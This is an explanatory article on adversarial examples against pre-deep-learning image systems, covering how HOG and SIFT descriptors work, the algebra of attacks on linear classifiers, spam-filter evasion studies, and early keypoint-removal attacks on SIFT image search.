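# Adversarial vulnerability of hand-crafted image features: HOG, SIFT and linear classifiers before and after deep networks

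## How images were recognised before deep networks, and what an adversarial example is

Hand-crafted image features are lists of numbers that a program computes from a picture by a fixed rule that people design, with no part learned from training data. Until about 2012, most systems for recognising objects in photographs computed these features, also called descriptors, and passed them to a fairly simple classifier or matching procedure. The two best-known descriptors are the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), used mostly for finding objects such as pedestrians and cars, and the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), used mostly for finding the same object or scene in different photographs. Deep neural networks, which learn their features from data, have since taken over most of this work.

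In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, yet deep networks misclassified them. They managed this for every image they tried, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that much simpler classifiers have the same weakness, though many readers took it for a flaw of deep networks in particular. Whether systems built on HOG and SIFT shared it is a separate question. The experiments on that question differ a good deal in what they altered and what they attacked, and understanding them requires knowing how the older systems worked.

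### From pixels to a HOG descriptor

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced HOG in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). The descriptor records the direction and strength of the edges in each small patch of an image and discards most other information. *See the Difference* (Chiu and Fritz, 2015) gives the formulas for each step.

HOG first measures how fast the brightness changes at each pixel. It subtracts the grey value of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour, which is equivalent to applying the filter [-1, 0, 1], and then does the same vertically. Suppose the left and right neighbours have the values 100 and 130, and the upper and lower neighbours 90 and 130. The horizontal difference is 30 and the vertical difference is 40. The edge strength is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the direction is the angle whose tangent is 40/30, about 53 degrees. In a colour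 image, the original version uses the colour channel with the strongest edge. HOG does not distinguish dark-to-light changes from light-to-dark ones, so directions run only from 0 to 180 degrees.

The program then divides the image into square cells of 8 by 8 pixels and builds a histogram for each cell, with nine bins that each cover 20 degrees of direction. It splits each pixel's edge strength between the two bins nearest the edge's direction. With bin centres at 10, 30, 50 degrees and so on, the pixel in the example adds about 42 of its 50 points to the bin at 50 degrees and about 8 to the bin at 70. The program also divides these points among the four nearest cells, in proportion to how close the pixel is to the centre of each. This splitting keeps the histograms from changing abruptly when an edge turns or moves a little.

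Finally, the program evens out the contrast. It groups neighbouring cells into blocks of 2 by 2, joins the four histograms in each block into a list of 36 numbers, and divides each number by the square root of the sum of their squares, with a small constant added to prevent division by zero. It does this for every possible block position, so the blocks overlap.

That overlap explains the size of the descriptor. The standard window for a pedestrian is 64 by 128 pixels, or 8 by 16 cells. A block of two by two cells, moving one cell at a time, fits into 7 positions across and 15 down, giving 105 blocks. Each block contributes 4 × 9 = 36 numbers, so the descriptor has 105 × 36 = 3,780. Before normalisation the window has only 8 × 16 × 9 = 1,152 histogram entries. The number of entries more than triples because most cells belong to four blocks and appear once in each, divided by a different total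 each time.

Dalal and Triggs tested each stage of the HOG detector and found that good results depended on fine-scale gradients, fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells and careful normalisation in overlapping blocks. The detector separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing MIT pedestrian dataset, so they built a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated images of people.

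HOG soon came in several versions, and the result of an attack on one need not hold for the others. The tutorial *HOG features*, from the open-source vision library VLFeat, describes two. The original yields 36 numbers per cell. A later variant yields 31 and also keeps directed gradients, which distinguish dark-to-light from light-to-dark changes. In their implementation, Chiu and Fritz left out the overlapping blocks and normalised the whole image at once.

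### Scoring a window, and the deformable part model

The descriptor says nothing yet about what is in the window. For that, Dalal and Triggs used a linear support vector machine (linear SVM), a type of linear classifier. Write the 3,780 numbers as φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The classifier has one weight for each, plus a constant b, and computes

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₃₇₈₀φ₃₇₈₀ + b.

If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a person. Because the score is a sum, many small changes to its inputs can add up to a large change in the score. Training sets the weights to leave the widest possible margin between windows with a person and windows without, with a penalty for each training window that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side.

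To search a whole photograph, the detector slides the window over it and scores every position, then shrinks the image slightly and repeats the process to find people of different sizes. In a 640 by 480 pixel image, with steps of 8 pixels, the full-size pass alone involves 73 × 45 = 3,285 windows. Nearly all of them contain no person, so even a modest error rate per window would produce many false alarms. To reduce these errors, developers ran an early detector over images without people, collected its worst mistakes, and trained it again with those "hard negatives" included.

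The combination became a standard tool. Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Why do linear SVMs trained on HOG features perform so well?*, counted 25 mentions of HOG on the results page of the 2012 PASCAL challenge, the main annual contest in object detection. They also clarified that such a detector is linear in the HOG numbers, but that those numbers are not linear in the pixels. If one squares the edge strengths and leaves out the normalisation, each HOG number becomes a weighted sum of products of pairs of nearby pixels. An argument about linear classifiers therefore applies directly to a change in the descriptor, but applies to a change in the pixels only through the HOG computation.

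A single rigid template works poorly for objects that bend or appear from different angles. The deformable part model (DPM), a leading detector from about 2008 to 2012, addressed this with more templates of the same sort. In *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues kept a coarse template for the whole object, called the root filter, and added smaller part filters at twice the resolution. For a face, the root might respond to the outline and the parts to the eyes, nose and mouth. Each part has a preferred position relative to the root, and moving it away incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. The total score is the root's score plus, for each part, the highest value of its score minus its penalty over all possible placements. To cover different views, DPM combines several such models, such as one for bicycles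 from the side and another for bicycles from the front, and uses the highest-scoring one.

These additions made detection more accurate. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (2013), a later account by the same group, reports that average precision for the class "person" (a summary of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) rose from 0.12 with one root filter to 0.42 with three models, parts and a choice between left-facing and right-facing versions. For an attacker, the DPM is still close to the simpler detector, because once the program has fixed which model applies and where the parts go, the score is again a weighted sum of HOG numbers and spring costs. However, a change to the image can also move the parts.

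### SIFT and image search

SIFT picks out distinctive spots, called keypoints, and describes the surroundings of each rather than a whole window. In *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004), the program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. A pixel becomes a candidate if its value in one of these difference images is higher, or lower, than those of all 26 neighbours (eight around it, nine at the finer scale and nine at the coarser). The program then discards candidates with little contrast (below 0.03 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) and candidates that lie along an edge, where the position is uncertain. In one of Lowe's pictures, the first test cut 832 candidates to 729 and the second cut those to 536. The program gives each surviving keypoint an orientation, the dominant edge direction around it,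 and makes all later measurements relative to that orientation and to the keypoint's scale. The descriptor resembles a small HOG. It is a 4 by 4 grid of histograms with 8 directions each, or 128 numbers in all. The program scales these to unit length, caps every value at 0.2 so that a few very strong edges cannot dominate, and rescales.

An image of 500 by 500 pixels gives about 2,000 keypoints, which image search compares with a database. For each keypoint, the system finds the closest stored descriptor and accepts the match only if its distance is less than 0.8 times the distance to the nearest descriptor from a different object. In Lowe's tests, this rule removed 90% of the false matches and lost fewer than 5% of the correct ones. The system then looks for clusters of at least three matches that agree on the object and its position, size and rotation, and checks each cluster with a more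 exact geometric fit. It doesn't use a trained classifier. To hide a picture from such a search, someone has to remove nearly all of its keypoints or spoil their matches, because three correct matches can be enough to identify it.

### Which changes the designers had in mind

Both descriptors are designed to be insensitive to certain changes in an image. Adding the same amount to every pixel, as a brighter exposure roughly does, leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged. Multiplying every pixel by a constant, as a change in contrast does, scales all edge strengths equally, and the normalisation cancels this scaling. Small shifts matter little because a histogram does not record where in its cell an edge lies; in SIFT, an edge sample can move by up to four sample positions and still count towards the same histogram. SIFT also compensates for rotation and size.

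Bristow and Lucey reasoned that if HOG tolerates shifts by design, a classifier without HOG should be able to learn that tolerance from enough shifted and stretched training pictures. They tested this on recognising facial expressions. HOG needed about 1,500 training examples to reach its best accuracy, while a classifier that used only products of nearby pixels came within 3 percentage points of HOG after 150,000. HOG's design therefore replaces a great many training examples of ordinary misalignment.

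Lowe tested SIFT against ordinary changes to images by rotating, shrinking and stretching 32 photographs, changing their brightness and contrast, and adding random noise. With noise of up to 10% of the brightness range on every pixel, 95% of the keypoints that SIFT found again in the right place also kept the right orientation. These tests are good evidence about how SIFT handles poor cameras and bad light, but little evidence about how it handles noise chosen by an opponent. Lowe did note that the maxima and minima from which SIFT takes its keypoints can be "quite unstable to small perturbations of the image" when they lie close together, but he treated this as a reason to sample fewer scales and keep the stable points, and did not consider security.

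Chosen changes can cause far more errors than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on two small neural networks for handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors. Chosen changes with an average size of about 0.06 made both networks wrong on every image.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a system misclassifies it, usually so slightly that a person would not notice or care. Computer security researchers use the term "evasion attack" for altering an input when the system is in use, after training has finished. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses both terms together in its official vocabulary and says that the change is "often" minimal, which allows for visible changes. Some early attacks on image systems needed visible changes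 to work.

Most recent work limits the size of a change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single pixel may change. Pixel values in ordinary digital images run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a pixel with the value 100 become anything from 92 to 108. The budget is only a proxy for what people can see. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of a quarter of the range from black to white on handwritten digits, and argued that this was fair because the images are essentially ink or no ink and people still read them easily. The same budget would be glaring on a photograph. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, likewise called better measures of visual similarity an important direction for research.

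In a white-box attack the attacker knows the target system completely. The usual method is to compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would increase the system's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once:

altered image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x).

Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever increases the error more. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and reached nearly the same level of error each time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is still unproven, but PGD became the standard test, and *Adversarial Robustness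 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it that way. Such attacks need a gradient. Chiu and Fritz showed that HOG has one almost everywhere, though hardly anyone computed it while HOG was in wide use.

A transfer attack requires no access to the target, because the attacker computes the change on another system and then tries it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this often works between neural networks, even when they have different numbers of layers or have learned from different images. Transfer attacks are still a weaker test than white-box attacks. One network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks classified 46% of small colour photographs correctly under their strongest white-box attack, and 64% under transfer attacks. A system that withstands a transfer attack may therefore still misclassify images altered by an attack designed for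 it. A successful transfer also needs a control, such as random noise of the same size, because a large enough disturbance will cause errors in almost any classifier.

### Three failures that look alike

A HOG detector can report a person where there is none for very different reasons, and the early literature does not always distinguish between them.

One is excessive sensitivity, the failure just defined, in which a small change to an image flips the system's decision. To demonstrate it, an experimenter needs an image that the system got right, an altered version that people would still describe the same way, and a wrong answer from the system on that version.

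A descriptor collision is nearly the reverse, in that two images look different to people but have the same or almost the same descriptor. Some collisions are unavoidable, because a descriptor that discards information must give the same result for many inputs. The original HOG, for example, gives a photograph and its negative exactly the same descriptor. Swapping black and white reverses the sign of every difference between neighbouring pixels but keeps its size, and HOG ignores the sign. No classifier that uses only the descriptor can distinguish the two pictures. A collision is a property of the descriptor, so one can establish it without running a classifier. It becomes an attack only when someone uses it to make a working system give a wrong answer.

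The last is the ordinary false alarm, a mistake on a picture that nobody has altered. Felzenszwalb and colleagues reported many of these for the DPM, which confused horses with cows and cars with buses. Its 20 highest-scoring false detections of cats were all of real cats' faces, and they counted as errors because the detector had boxed the face and the contest rules required the whole animal. Developers knew such mistakes well and collected them as hard negatives. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to hard negatives. The important difference is that hard negatives are found by searching existing pictures, whereas an adversarial example comes from an optimisation that can produce pictures no camera is likely to take.

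## Linear classifiers misled by small changes: spam filters, digits and photographs

The last stage of a HOG detector is a linear classifier, which computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore calculate which small change to the inputs will move the score furthest, and by how much. Researchers were doing this for spam filters by 2004, almost ten years before the best-known results on images.

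### How far a small change can move a score

In compact form, a linear classifier's score is w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights and w·x is the weighted sum. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. If an attacker adds a change r to the inputs, the new score is

w·(x + r) + b = (w·x + b) + w·r.

The shift in score, w·r, depends on the weights and the change but not on the original input. A change that lowers one picture's score therefore lowers every other picture's score by the same amount, as long as no pixel value would have to go beyond black or white.

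Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The term wᵢrᵢ can then contribute at most ε|wᵢ|, which happens when rᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. Adding up the terms, the largest possible shift is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. To lower the score by this amount, the attacker reverses all the signs. Goodfellow and colleagues write the same quantity as εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The n is the important part. A larger picture has more pixels, so the possible shift grows even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

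An attacker might instead face a limit on the overall length of the change, ‖r‖ = √(r₁² + … + rₙ²). For a given length, w·r is largest when r points in the same direction as w, and it then equals ‖w‖ × ‖r‖. To reach the decision boundary, where the score is zero, the attacker needs a shift that exactly cancels the current score. The shortest change that does this has length

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

This is the distance from the input to the boundary. Halving all the weights and b halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which leaves the distance unchanged, so shrinking the weights this way does not make a classifier safer.

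For example, suppose a linear classifier for pictures of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 weights of the same size m, some positive and some negative. If every pixel changes by one grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, in the direction of its weight, the score shifts by 10,000m. If each pixel instead moves up or down one level at random, most of the contributions cancel, so the average shift is zero and the typical size is √10,000 × m = 100m. The aligned change therefore shifts the score a hundred times as much as a typical random one, although both alter every pixel by the same amount and a person could see neither.

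Now suppose the picture's score is 5,000m. Since ‖w‖ = √(10,000m²) = 100m, the boundary is 5,000m / 100m = 50 grey levels away. This is a distance in 10,000 dimensions, so spread evenly it comes to half a grey level per pixel. In practice the attacker would change slightly more than half of the pixels by one level each. Random noise would typically have to alter every pixel by about 50 levels to move the score as far, and half of the time the score would move the wrong way.

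The result depends heavily on the assumed score of 5,000m. If the two classes differed by 100 grey levels at every pixel, always in the direction of the weight, a typical picture would score around 500,000m and the attacker would need to change every pixel by 50 levels. Algebra is enough to calculate the size of the shift, but finding how close real inputs lie to the boundary requires an experiment.

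### Spam filters

A spam filter of the early 2000s typically had one input for each word in its vocabulary, set to 1 if the word appeared in the message and 0 otherwise. The most popular type was naive Bayes, which treats words as independent pieces of evidence. It is a linear classifier because taking logarithms turns its product of probabilities into a sum of word weights. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A spammer who adds a word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail therefore lowers the message's spam score by about 2.3.

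Spammers were already altering messages by trial and error to get past filters when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues turned this into a mathematical problem in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and earns a reward if the message gets through. They assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely, which makes this a white-box attack. Finding the set of changes that gets a message through with the smallest total penalty is computationally hard in general. But when the spammer can only add words, at a fixed penalty per word, the solution is to add words starting with those that lower the spam score most, until the score falls below the threshold.

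They tested the attack on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them legitimate and 481 spam. Before the attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a standard lexical database, the filter missed 408. Twenty extra words are easy to see, so these are evasion attacks in the broad sense, in which the change only has to leave the message useful to the sender.

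Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that works out which messages a spammer would have altered and corrects for the changes. When the spammer added words, it missed 93 messages, about as many as the ordinary filter missed with no attack. However, this result assumes the spammer keeps attacking the old filter. When the researchers let both sides take turns, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that had helped the spammer became suspicious through overuse, the spammer dropped them, and after a while they helped again.

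Knowing all the weights is a strong assumption, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked what an attacker can do without knowing them. Their attacker can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The attacker takes a blocked message and an accepted one and changes the first into the second, one word at a time, until the filter accepts it. The last word changed must have a nonzero weight, and the messages just before and after that change are usually close to the decision boundary, where the effect of other words is easy to test.

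Lowd and Meek proved that such an attacker can recover all the weights to any desired accuracy with a manageable number of tests if the inputs can take any value. The task is harder when inputs can only be 0 or 1. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is then, in the worst case, as hard as some of the hardest standard problems in computing. The attacker can still disguise a message without learning all the weights. The attacker starts from an accepted message and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek proved that this method never ends up with more than twice the smallest possible number of changes.

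They tried the method on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a linear classifier that learns its weights by fitting the boundary between the classes directly. The median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and no disguise took more than one and a half times the minimum number of changes. Finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first useful word.

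A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested cruder attacks and measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Without sending any test messages, a spammer could choose words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. About 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. When the spammer used some 60,000 to 70,000 test messages to find the best words, the numbers fell to 29 and 9. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because many spam messages of the time already contained random words and the filters had learned to associate them with spam. As with pixels, the attack's success depended on which inputs changed, not just on how much they changed.

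The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but it was easier to mislead with well-chosen words because it relied on a few very large weights. Its strongest single indicator of legitimate mail moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. The only defence they found effective was retraining the filters often on recent spam, which brought both back to roughly their original accuracy. This defence depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words.

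### A gradient attack on digits and PDF files

Early work on linear classifiers almost always used spam as its example, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, and by the early 2010s many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) tested that hope in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, using a method that works on both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

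Their attack starts from an input that the classifier correctly labels as malicious and lowers its score in small steps along the gradient, much as PGD does, with a fixed limit on the distance from the original. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights w at every input, so the attack keeps moving in one direction. For a nonlinear classifier, the direction changes along the way, and the path may lead to a region with no training data, where the score may stop falling before the input escapes detection. To avoid this, Biggio and colleagues added an optional second term, which they called mimicry, that draws the input towards known harmless examples.

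They first illustrated the method on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A linear SVM took the 784 pixel values as input and had been trained on only 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker knew the classifier completely and could change the picture by a total of 5,000 grey levels summed over all pixels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or alter every pixel by about 6 levels. The attack reached this limit in 500 steps of 10 levels each.

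Biggio and colleagues showed the result for a single 3, first when the SVM began to classify it as a 7 and again after the 500 steps. Without mimicry, the final picture looked only slightly like a 7, but the SVM reliably misclassified it. With mimicry, it looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. A person might also hesitate over the mixture, so it is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. The researchers wanted the classifier to be confidently wrong, not the change to be hard to see, because a defender could adjust the threshold to stop an attack that barely crossed the boundary. They called the experiment a toy example and gave no success rate for it. It shows that following the gradient can mislead a linear classifier on pixels, but gives little evidence of how often this works or how small the change can be.

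Later accounts disagree about which kind of classifier the 2013 digit experiment attacked. *Wild Patterns* describes the digit images as attacks on nonlinear learning algorithms. The 2013 paper specifies a linear SVM, and so does *AdversariaLib* (2016), a description of the group's software, which includes the experiment as a demonstration. The difference matters somewhat to the dispute over who first found adversarial examples. For hand-crafted features, the linear version is more interesting because HOG detectors normally used a linear SVM too.

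The main experiment tested classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting how often each of about 100 keywords appears in a file's internal structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing parts of a PDF tends to break it. A linear SVM almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Because the SVM's gradient was constant, the attack added the most helpful keyword until it reached the highest count allowed, then moved on to the next.

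An SVM with a nonlinear scoring function was somewhat harder to evade, and small neural networks seemed much harder. However, much of the networks' apparent strength came from a weakness in the attack. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was too small to guide the attack, which succeeded far more often once Biggio and colleagues added mimicry. They also tested attackers who did not know the classifier and trained their own copy on 100 example files, using the target's answers as labels. This early form of transfer attack worked nearly as well as an attack with full knowledge of the classifier.

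### Digit classifiers without hidden layers

The papers that made adversarial examples famous in deep learning also report results on linear classifiers, which give much better measurements than the single 3. Szegedy and colleagues trained three classifiers with no hidden layers on the same MNIST pixels as their neural networks. Each classifier computes ten scores, one per digit, as weighted sums of the pixels and chooses the digit with the highest score. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The choice between two digits depends only on the difference between their scores, which is also a weighted sum of the pixels, so the earlier algebra applies to each pair.

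The three classifiers differed in their weight decay, a penalty during training that discourages large weights. For each classifier, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each training image that would cause a misclassification, and averaged the sizes of these changes. They measured size as the root mean square over the pixels, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1. As a control, they added random noise of two strengths.

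| Classifier | Test error, unaltered images | Average change that makes every image wrong | Error with random noise of 0.1 | Error with random noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
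| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |

The first linear classifier needed a change of 0.062, or about 16 grey levels, which is between the figures for the two networks. Random noise of 0.1 did not raise the linear classifiers' error rates, and noise of 0.3, nearly five times the size of the chosen change, raised the first one's error only to 15.6%. The algebra predicts this gap between the effects of aligned and random changes.

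The comparison with the networks needs care because the search method finds the smallest change exactly for a linear classifier but can get stuck for a network. The true minimum for the networks may therefore be lower than the table shows. The linear classifiers were also much less accurate to begin with, so some of the images counted as "wrong" needed no change at all.

Stronger weight decay more than doubled the change an attacker needed, from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error on unaltered test digits from 7.4% to 20%. This classifier was the most resistant of the linear ones. Szegedy and colleagues described its weight decay as extreme and chose it to see whether adversarial examples would still exist. The spam filters had shown a milder trade-off between resistance and accuracy.

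Some changes designed for one classifier also misled others. The first linear classifier misclassified 29% and 38% of images with changes designed for the two networks, compared with about 7% of unchanged images. The networks misclassified only 2% to 4% of images with changes designed for the first linear classifier, but 47% to 48% with the larger changes designed for the third. Random noise twice as large as these last changes caused errors on no more than 5% of images, so size alone does not explain the errors.

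Goodfellow and colleagues attacked linear classifiers with the one-step method, FGSM. In their simplest case, they used logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its single score into a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for this classifier, because changing each pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight is provably the most damaging change possible when no pixel may change by more than ε. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% on the altered ones. To a person, the pattern of changes had no obvious connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

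With all ten digits and the same budget, a linear softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. A maxout network, a type of deep network in use at the time, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The budget of 0.25 is 64 grey levels on every pixel. That is about four times the change Szegedy and colleagues needed, by the measure used in the table, so the result shows how badly a linear classifier can fail but not how small a change can make it fail. The random noise in the table is again a rough control. At 0.3, it is larger than the FGSM change, yet similar classifiers still identified more than three-quarters of the digits.

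Logistic regression is also simple to train against such an attack. The worst change within the budget always lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so one can subtract that amount from that score for every training image and then train as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this rule, which favours weights that separate the classes well relative to their total size. But they argued that it can help a linear classifier only to a limited extent. A classifier that resists small changes should have a nearly constant score around each training image and still give different scores to different images. A weighted sum cannot do both, because it has the same slope everywhere. A network with a hidden layer can in principle, but ordinary training does not make it do so.

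A radial basis function network is confident only near certain stored patterns. FGSM made one misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, so not all simple classifiers make such errors with high confidence. However, the network is of limited use because it handles ordinary variation in the images poorly.

In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave some digit a probability above one half. The softmax classifier made this error on 59.8% of the images, and the radial basis function network on none. A weighted sum can grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data, so a linear classifier may be most confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. This failure differs from sensitivity to small changes because the noise images were not made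 by altering images that the classifier had got right.

### A linear classifier on photographs

Handwritten digits are small and nearly black and white, and a changed background is easier to see on them than on a photograph. In the blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2015) aimed to show on photographs, as Goodfellow and colleagues had on digits, that small changes can mislead even the simplest classifiers.

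Karpathy trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, the standard object-recognition dataset of 1.2 million photographs labelled in a thousand categories, after shrinking the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier had one list of weights per category, with one weight for every pixel value, so each list can be displayed as a picture. To make the classifier report a chosen category, Karpathy added a faint copy of that category's weights to a photograph, which required no gradient computation through layers.

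If wₖ is the list of weights for category k, adding α times wₖ to the image raises that category's score by α‖wₖ‖². The score of another category j changes by α(wⱼ·wₖ), which is usually less because the two lists of weights are only partly alike. As α grows, category k eventually overtakes the others. A larger α makes the change more visible, but with thousands of inputs a small α is often enough, for the same reason as in the example with 10,000 pixels.

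The demonstration's weak point is the classifier's low accuracy on unaltered photographs. It ranked the right category first about 3% of the time and in its top five about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% and 0.5% for random guessing. About 97% of the photographs therefore could not yield an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the classifier was wrong about them before any attack. Karpathy showed that small changes to photographs can change a linear classifier's answer. That supports the algebra, but it is weak evidence that a good linear system would be just as easy to mislead.

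### From pixels to descriptors

All of these attacks on linear image classifiers acted on raw pixels. Against a HOG detector, the attacker can change the descriptor only by changing the picture. The overlapping blocks repeat most histogram entries, so the descriptor's numbers cannot vary independently. Most small changes to them therefore match no picture, and this is usually true of the change that the formula gives as the most damaging.

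For a sufficiently small change r to the pixels, a HOG detector's score shifts by approximately v·r, where v lists how strongly the score responds to each pixel. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the largest shift is about ε times the sum of the absolute values in v. These sensitivities take the place of the weights in a linear classifier on raw pixels, but they vary from picture to picture and depend on the edges already present. The experiments on raw pixels don't show how large they are. HOG might smooth away most of a small change, or its normalisation might amplify the change where contrast is low.

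The accuracy of the classifiers is another reason for caution. HOG became popular because linear classifiers work well on it, but on pixels they work badly for photographs and only moderately well for the ten digits. Part of their fragility on pixels may come from using them for tasks that a weighted sum of pixels cannot do. The best evidence against this explanation is the logistic regression for 3s and 7s, which was 98.4% accurate on unaltered digits and failed almost completely under attack, although the task was easy and the attack was allowed relatively large changes.

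Another classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested is structured more like a HOG detector. It computes 400 features with an autoencoder, a network that learns to describe images without using their labels, then applies a linear softmax classifier to them. The features stayed fixed while the classifier was trained. The attack had to alter these features by changing pixels, as an attack on a HOG detector would. It made the system misclassify every training image, with an average change of 0.086. This was somewhat more than the change needed to fool the two ordinary networks, but random noise of 0.1 caused only 0.8% errors. So a fixed layer of features between the pixels and a linear classifier does not by itself stop such attacks. However, these features were smooth functions learned from data, while HOG sorts edges into bins and normalises them by rules that people chose.

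The spam filters did use hand-designed features, but an attacker could set each one at will, because adding a word to a message switches on the input for that word. Biggio and colleagues noted that the features in their own examples could also be set directly, but that some more complex features are hard to invert, meaning it is difficult to find a real object with the desired feature values. For such cases they suggested modifying the real object at every step of the attack, so that its features follow the intended path as closely as possible. For HOG, this would mean changing the pixels slightly, recomputing the descriptor, and repeating until the detector changed its answer.

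## Attacks on SIFT image search and forgery detection, 2009 to 2013

SIFT image search matches keypoints rather than using a trained classifier, so someone who wants to hide a pirated picture from it has to disrupt the matches without visibly damaging the picture. Security researchers began publishing such attacks in 2009, but the first one failed when another group repeated it on a realistic system.

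### Removing keypoints, and a failed repetition

The difference images in which SIFT looks for keypoints are the output of a filter, whose response at each pixel is a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Hsu, Lu and Pei (2009), in *Secure and Robust SIFT*, used the fact that a tie between neighbouring responses is enough to disqualify a keypoint. Their attack takes the strongest response near a keypoint and the second-strongest, and computes the difference

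d = D(x₁, y₁) − D(x₂, y₂).

The attack then adds a small patch that lowers one response and raises the other until the difference between them, d, is zero. No pixel now stands out, so SIFT no longer reports a keypoint there. In *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (Do, Kijak and colleagues, 2010), the patch covers only pixels that influence just one of the two responses. The change at each pixel is inversely proportional to the filter's weight there. To limit the damage, the attacker applies a patch only if no pixel in it changes by more than α times its own value. With α = 0.2, a pixel with the value 100 can change by at most 20, while α = 12 hardly limits the changes except in very dark areas.

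Hsu and colleagues argued that this could stop a search system from recognising a pirated copy. As evidence, they reported how much image quality fell in three standard test pictures when they removed from 10% to 90% of the keypoints. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses in decibels how close an altered picture is to the original. A PSNR of 30 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 grey levels per pixel, and 50 dB to less than 1. As a defence, they proposed transforming each picture with a secret key before looking for keypoints, so that an attacker could not tell where the keypoints would be.

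Do and colleagues, who worked on image search in Rennes, were alarmed by this claim and tested it on their own system. They downloaded 100,000 random pictures from Flickr and indexed their roughly 103 million SIFT descriptors. They picked 1,000 of the pictures, attacked each at seven strengths, from α = 0.2 to α = 12, and used the results as queries. For comparison, they applied 49 ordinary distortions, such as rotation, cropping and filtering, to each of the 1,000 pictures, which brought the total to 56,000 queries.

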